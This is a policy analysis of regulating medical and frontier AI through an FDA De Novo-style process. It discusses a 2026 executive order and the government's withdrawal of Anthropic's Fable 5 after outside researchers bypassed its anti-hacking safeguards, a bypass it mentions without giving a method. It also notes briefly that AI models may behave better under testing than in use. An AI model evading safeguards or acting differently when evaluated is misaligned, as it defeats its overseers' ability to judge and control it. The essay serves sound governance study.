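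The idea makes most sense for failures that appear only in use, such as those caused by a model update. It makes less sense for failures that a premarket test could catch, because patients would bear the harm while the maker collected the data. Monitoring would also have to be active, because a lack of complaints, as with the retinal software, is weak evidence of safety.

### The case for licensing AI like clinicians

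The FDA calls its two-stage evaluation "competency-based" and says it was inspired by how clinicians earn their credentials. Innolitics lists three academic works that the FDA cites: one by Patel and Blumenthal, one by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, and one by Freyer and colleagues. According to the FDA's summary, quoted by Eglovitch, two recent studies conclude that generative AI is "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device regulation to evaluate effectively. The studies propose a system modeled on medical training, with licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic reevaluation and public reporting.

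No medical school tests students on every case they will see. Examiners test a sample, supervisors watch the new doctor at work, and the license covers a defined scope of practice. Advocates think a system with open-ended inputs needs the same combination, because a trial of one task would provide little evidence of how it performs on others.

The analogy is weaker for the exam than for supervision and reevaluation. An exam works for doctors partly because examiners know much about what people who pass it can do. A model may pass the same exam and then fail at something any doctor would find easy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) makes a related objection in its comment to the FDA. It wants tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs urgent care, under defined conditions, and warns against implying that a system has general, humanlike competence.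 The FDA's proposal partly addresses this objection, since it would still tie each evaluation to an intended use.

U.S. states license doctors, while the FDA regulates devices. Some legal experts doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

### Responses to the discussion paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of the main disputes is over the purpose of the two risk axes. Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how the axes relate to classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

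The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the axes to guide risk management and decide how much evidence to collect. But it argues that they cannot by themselves determine a device's class, whether it has a predicate or which pathway it takes, because the statute already settles those questions. It also fears that sharp lines on the grid would encourage makers to design around the categories instead of reducing risk.

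The Chamber is right about the law, because a function's risk does not determine whether it has a predicate. The grid could still help with De Novo requests, where the FDA must decide whether special controls are sufficient. A function that acts alone in an emergency needs stricter controls than one that gives general information.

Lenz thinks the FDA has skipped an earlier step by not discussing how to write design requirements for software whose outputs vary. Makers normally set a device's pass marks from those requirements. Lenz also notes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for testing that device makers already do.

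Provider groups want the FDA to hold developers, not doctors, responsible for safety and performance because, they say, developers are best placed to evaluate their products (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). The American Medical Association (AMA) announced that it had called for risk-based oversight in its response. In June, it had adopted policies to keep AI under physician oversight (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). Those policies conflict with the fully autonomous functions on the FDA's grid.

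Some critics want the FDA to look beyond products that companies present as medical. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots and AI companions need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the emphasis on monitoring but considered commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. The FDA cannot easily regulate these chatbots through De Novo, because the pathway begins with a maker that offers a product for a medical purpose.

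### TEMPO and access before authorization

Many companies are avoiding FDA review by building generative AI tools that do not need it, such as administrative software. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive. In 2024, Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users personalized wellness recommendations, and said the feature did not need a premarket submission.

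Through a pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), the FDA also lets some companies provide digital health devices to patients without premarket authorization while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. A predicate is hard to find for this kind of patient-facing conversation.

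Participants in the TEMPO pilot gather evidence while patients use the device, rather than before sale as De Novo requires. Admission to the pilot does not classify the device, so it does not create a device type, special controls or a predicate for other makers. The data could later support a De Novo request, and might show problems that a small trial would miss.

The main objection is that patients rely on a product before the FDA has decided whether it works. That matters particularly in mental health, where a bad response could harm someone in crisis. Real-world data may not show whether the product works, because even if patients improve during AI therapy, the company still needs a suitable comparison group to show that the therapy was the cause.

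## Could a similar process govern new capabilities in general-purpose AI?

The FDA's authority depends on a medical purpose, so a De Novo-type process for general-purpose AI would need a new law and probably a different regulator. Several people and organizations have proposed an "FDA for AI," but most have modeled it on the approval of drugs or high-risk devices. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, in which a regulator requires testing and can block a product based on the results.

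### What the proposals borrow

Andrew Tutt's law review article *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed drug-style approval, in which a federal agency would have to find certain complex and dangerous algorithms safe and effective before anyone could sell them. In 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment, but he did not specify a device class or regulatory pathway.

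The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) explicitly uses class III review as its model. Drawing on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, it concludes that foundation models are at least as complex as class III devices, more novel, and potentially as dangerous. It recommends requiring approval before release and a second approval for applications in high-risk areas. The institute treats novelty as a reason for more scrutiny, whereas Congress created De Novo because new devices were getting more scrutiny than their risks justified.

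The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) covers the FDA's work broadly, including the difficulties of copying it. It draws lessons from approval before sale but does not endorse a new agency.

A proposal from ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants to prohibit superintelligent AI, is closer to the FDA's use of predicates. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes licenses for training large models, running large data centers, and building applications on licensed models. The regulator would automatically approve license applications that are "substantially similar" to existing licenses and bring no significant capability upgrade. This is looser than 510(k), in which the FDA still reviews the comparison.

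*Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), part of a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, also draws on 510(k). It suggests that premarket notification could suit limited-risk AI systems, but warns that notification could slow development.

No one appears to have made a detailed proposal to use De Novo itself for general-purpose AI. ControlAI and NTIA come closest, with a sentence or two each. Both describe an easier route for products that pose moderate risk or resemble earlier ones, but neither explains how a regulator would assess the first product of its kind and write rules for later products like it.

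### A reconstructed process

The process below is therefore a reconstruction that applies the steps of De Novo to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The hypothetical model can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help, and does so better than any model on the market.

1. The developer may not release the model generally until the regulator decides. This strict default applies because the capability is new, whatever its actual risk.
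2. The developer files a request that describes the capability, lists the harms that could follow from use or misuse, and matches each harm to a safeguard. The request includes test results, and outside testers try to defeat the safeguards.
3. If the safeguards are adequate, the regulator authorizes the model and publishes controls for that capability. For hacking, these could include filters that block requests for attack code, identity checks for users of an unfiltered version, and monitoring for misuse.
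4. The developer of a later model with a similar level of hacking ability files a shorter notification. That developer must still test its own model and meet the published controls. A model with much greater ability needs a new request.

De Novo works only for risks that known controls can contain. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, one successful attempt to bypass the safeguards could be catastrophic, and a regulator might find no adequate controls. That model would need a stricter route, such as individual review with very limited access, or a ban. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most catastrophic risks may call for stringent rules from the start, because society may not be able to recover and learn from the first disaster. One model can also have several dangerous capabilities, so a regulator could not clear the whole model by authorizing only its hacking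 capability.

### What would the regulator be regulating?

A drug regulator approves a molecule, which stays the same after approval. AI models are harder to define, according to Carpenter and Ezell, because other companies can modify them. Fine-tuning, or further training on selected data, can change a model's behavior, and software that lets the model use tools can extend its abilities. It is also unclear whether a model with nearly the same design and data as an older one should count as new.

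The best approach is to regulate a capability, tested under set conditions that include tools and fine-tuning. Developers would repeat the test after major changes to the model. This works less well for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards, so the regulator would have to judge those models as if they had none.

A medical device's intended use largely determines how it is tested, but general-purpose models also have no single intended use. ControlAI's proposal would require application developers to declare their purposes and sectors. That could help with a banking or tutoring product, but it would do little about misuse, since an attacker and a defender may both ask a model to find flaws in code. The controls therefore have to cover what users can get the model to do, whatever purpose the developer offers it for.

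Responsibility may also be divided, with one company training the model, another running it, and a third building it into a product. Carpenter and Ezell note that companies further down the chain often lack the expertise and confidential information to test a model properly. The regulator could assign each control to the company able to carry it out, much as ControlAI proposes separate licenses. It could also require model developers to file confidential details, which would be voluntary under the FDA's proposed "master files."

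### Can the regulator measure the risk?

Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate their frequency from large trials. Nothing comparable exists for AI, which Carpenter and Ezell consider perhaps the most important obstacle to approval regulation. People may be unable to estimate how likely the harms they can list are, and may fail to imagine others. For example, regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not test a severe enough fall in house prices. AI models may also behave better during tests than in use.

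A regulator could measure the capability instead of estimating the eventual harm. Drug regulators accept some substitute measures, such as tumor growth in place of survival. The number of real software flaws a model can exploit could similarly stand in for the harm it might cause. But medical researchers have had decades to compare their substitutes with what happens to patients, and they still argue about them. The approach is most promising for hacking, where the tests closely resemble the real activity, and it offers little protection against harms nobody has thought to test for.

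Some risks also extend beyond a product's users, since an attacker can use a model to harm other people. A failed drug usually goes unused, but someone could steal an unreleased model and run it elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval before large training runs. De Novo has no equivalent requirement because it controls sale. A law could require strong security during development and give defenders access to the model before the public, but neither measure would stop a foreign developer from releasing a similar model.

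Enforcement is the other main obstacle that Carpenter and Ezell identify. Large training runs need so much computing power that data center operators might be able to detect unreported ones, although cheaper training would make this harder. Duties after release are difficult to enforce even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to conduct further studies. A process that relied on monitoring would need penalties for developers who failed to do it.

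Carpenter and Ezell raise objections to approval regulation for AI but do not conclude that it is impossible. They argue that regulators learn. After the 1906 drug law, the US government could only inspect drugs and remove them from sale. It began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. This history favors starting with capabilities that testers can measure reasonably well, such as hacking.

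### Speed and gradual drift

Review times could be a serious problem. The FDA's recent De Novo decisions took about eight months on average, but Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026 and Mythos 5 about two months later. Testing could begin during development, and the regulator could authorize some updates in advance, as the FDA does with predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). The shorter route would also speed up review of later models. But leading developers would often introduce new capabilities, so they would repeatedly face the slowest review.

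A deadline would help only if the regulator could meet it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal to require evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline. The institute warns that the requirement would therefore have force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools. By contrast, a device awaiting a De Novo decision stays off the market even if the FDA is late.

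The shorter route could also let capabilities drift upward, as chains of predicates have let medical software move far from its origins. Suppose the regulator allows a new model to score up to two percentage points higher on a hacking test than the model its developer names for comparison. After ten steps, a model could score 20 points higher than the one the regulator originally examined. The regulator could prevent this by comparing every new model with the original or by setting a fixed ceiling. It would also need to replace tests that had become too easy, because their scores might not show a large improvement.

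### How to tell what is new

The process also needs a measure that separates new capabilities from old ones. ControlAI would require a license for training runs above 10^25 operations. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training begins, but the count doesn't predict which abilities a model will gain. Carpenter and Ezell note that critics have faulted US and EU definitions of risky foundation models for covering too many kinds of system or too few.

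The regulator could still use computing power to decide which models to examine. It would then need tests of specific abilities to determine whether a model can do something new, and whether a later model is similar enough for the shorter route.

### The White House order

The US government has set up a process based on models' cyber capabilities. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of those capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model."

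The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could ask the government whether a model was covered, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Under Section 5(c), the order gives nobody rights to enforce against the government.

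The order's threshold and early access resemble the beginning of a De Novo process. But the order provides no request that the government must decide, no controls for later models, and no appeal.

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable

The government blocked a model ten days after the order, before the framework was due. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organizations. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against hacking.

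Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11. The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to an Anthropic source cited in Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

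Anthropic did not comply by that deadline, and that evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls. Foreign nationals could no longer use either model without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that the bypass revealed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. In later tests, which Anthropic described on June 30, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic was essentially making a predicate argument by claiming that the behavior was no more dangerous than what was already on the market.

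Administration officials compared the whole model instead. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, the company was right that the demonstration did not reveal a new capability. But the government could still reasonably worry that a better bypass would unlock the more powerful abilities that Fable's safeguards block. A De Novo-type process would have to specify in advance which comparison to use.

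The administration also said it had tried to avoid the controls. A senior official called them "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us," according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have prevented the shutdown by fixing the problem or pausing access. Officials wanted models at or above Mythos's level to go through the government first so it could strengthen its own defenses.

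Trust had already declined because of Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic added about 50 organizations to an approved list of 111, including a South Korean company that officials suspected of ties to China. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connected the controls to China. Anthropic, however, said officials had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks about the bypass.

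The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned on July 1 with a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging bypasses. One criterion is how much a bypass lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow.

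### Informal vetting and its critics

The order rules out mandatory licensing under its own framework, but the government achieved much the same result with separate export-control powers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5," according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the controls were on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress did not design those powers for publicly accessible AI systems.

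The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the arrangement a licensing system in disguise and in some ways worse than a formal one. Nobody outside the government knows what made Fable too dangerous, or what would make a future model safe enough. A statutory regulator would have to give public reasons, hear criticism and allow appeals. Cato also opposes FDA-style approval, which it expects to adapt slowly and be open to industry capture and political retaliation. It wants Congress to set narrow rules for significant risks, with checks on the regulator.

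Cato overstates its case when it writes that Anthropic claimed the government had assured it the model was safe. Anthropic's two statements mention joint testing but no such assurance, and its source told Axios only that the government had not objected to the release. Cato's broader criticism is sound. Anthropic, on the other side of the licensing debate, makes a similar complaint in its June 12 statement. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process set by law.

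Later events have strengthened the complaint about secrecy. The White House said it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that federal agencies also faced a lawsuit that month amid criticism of the secrecy.

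The government has good reason to keep some test questions secret, because developers could train models on them and attackers might learn from them. These risks do not justify hiding the whole process, since a regulator could publish the criteria, the required controls and the route of appeal while keeping the questions classified.

### Bills in Congress

In July 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, which would create federal oversight of frontier AI. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

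The bill grew out of a broader draft the two had released earlier. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* explains that the draft relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency power to veto a release. That approach could provide the public rules the White House framework lacks, but it omits De Novo's strict default.

An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, is closer to approval regulation. It would bar companies from deploying models trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they complied with an Energy Department evaluation program, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Because the threshold is based on training computation, the bill would cover a very large model with no new abilities but miss a smaller one with a dangerous new ability.
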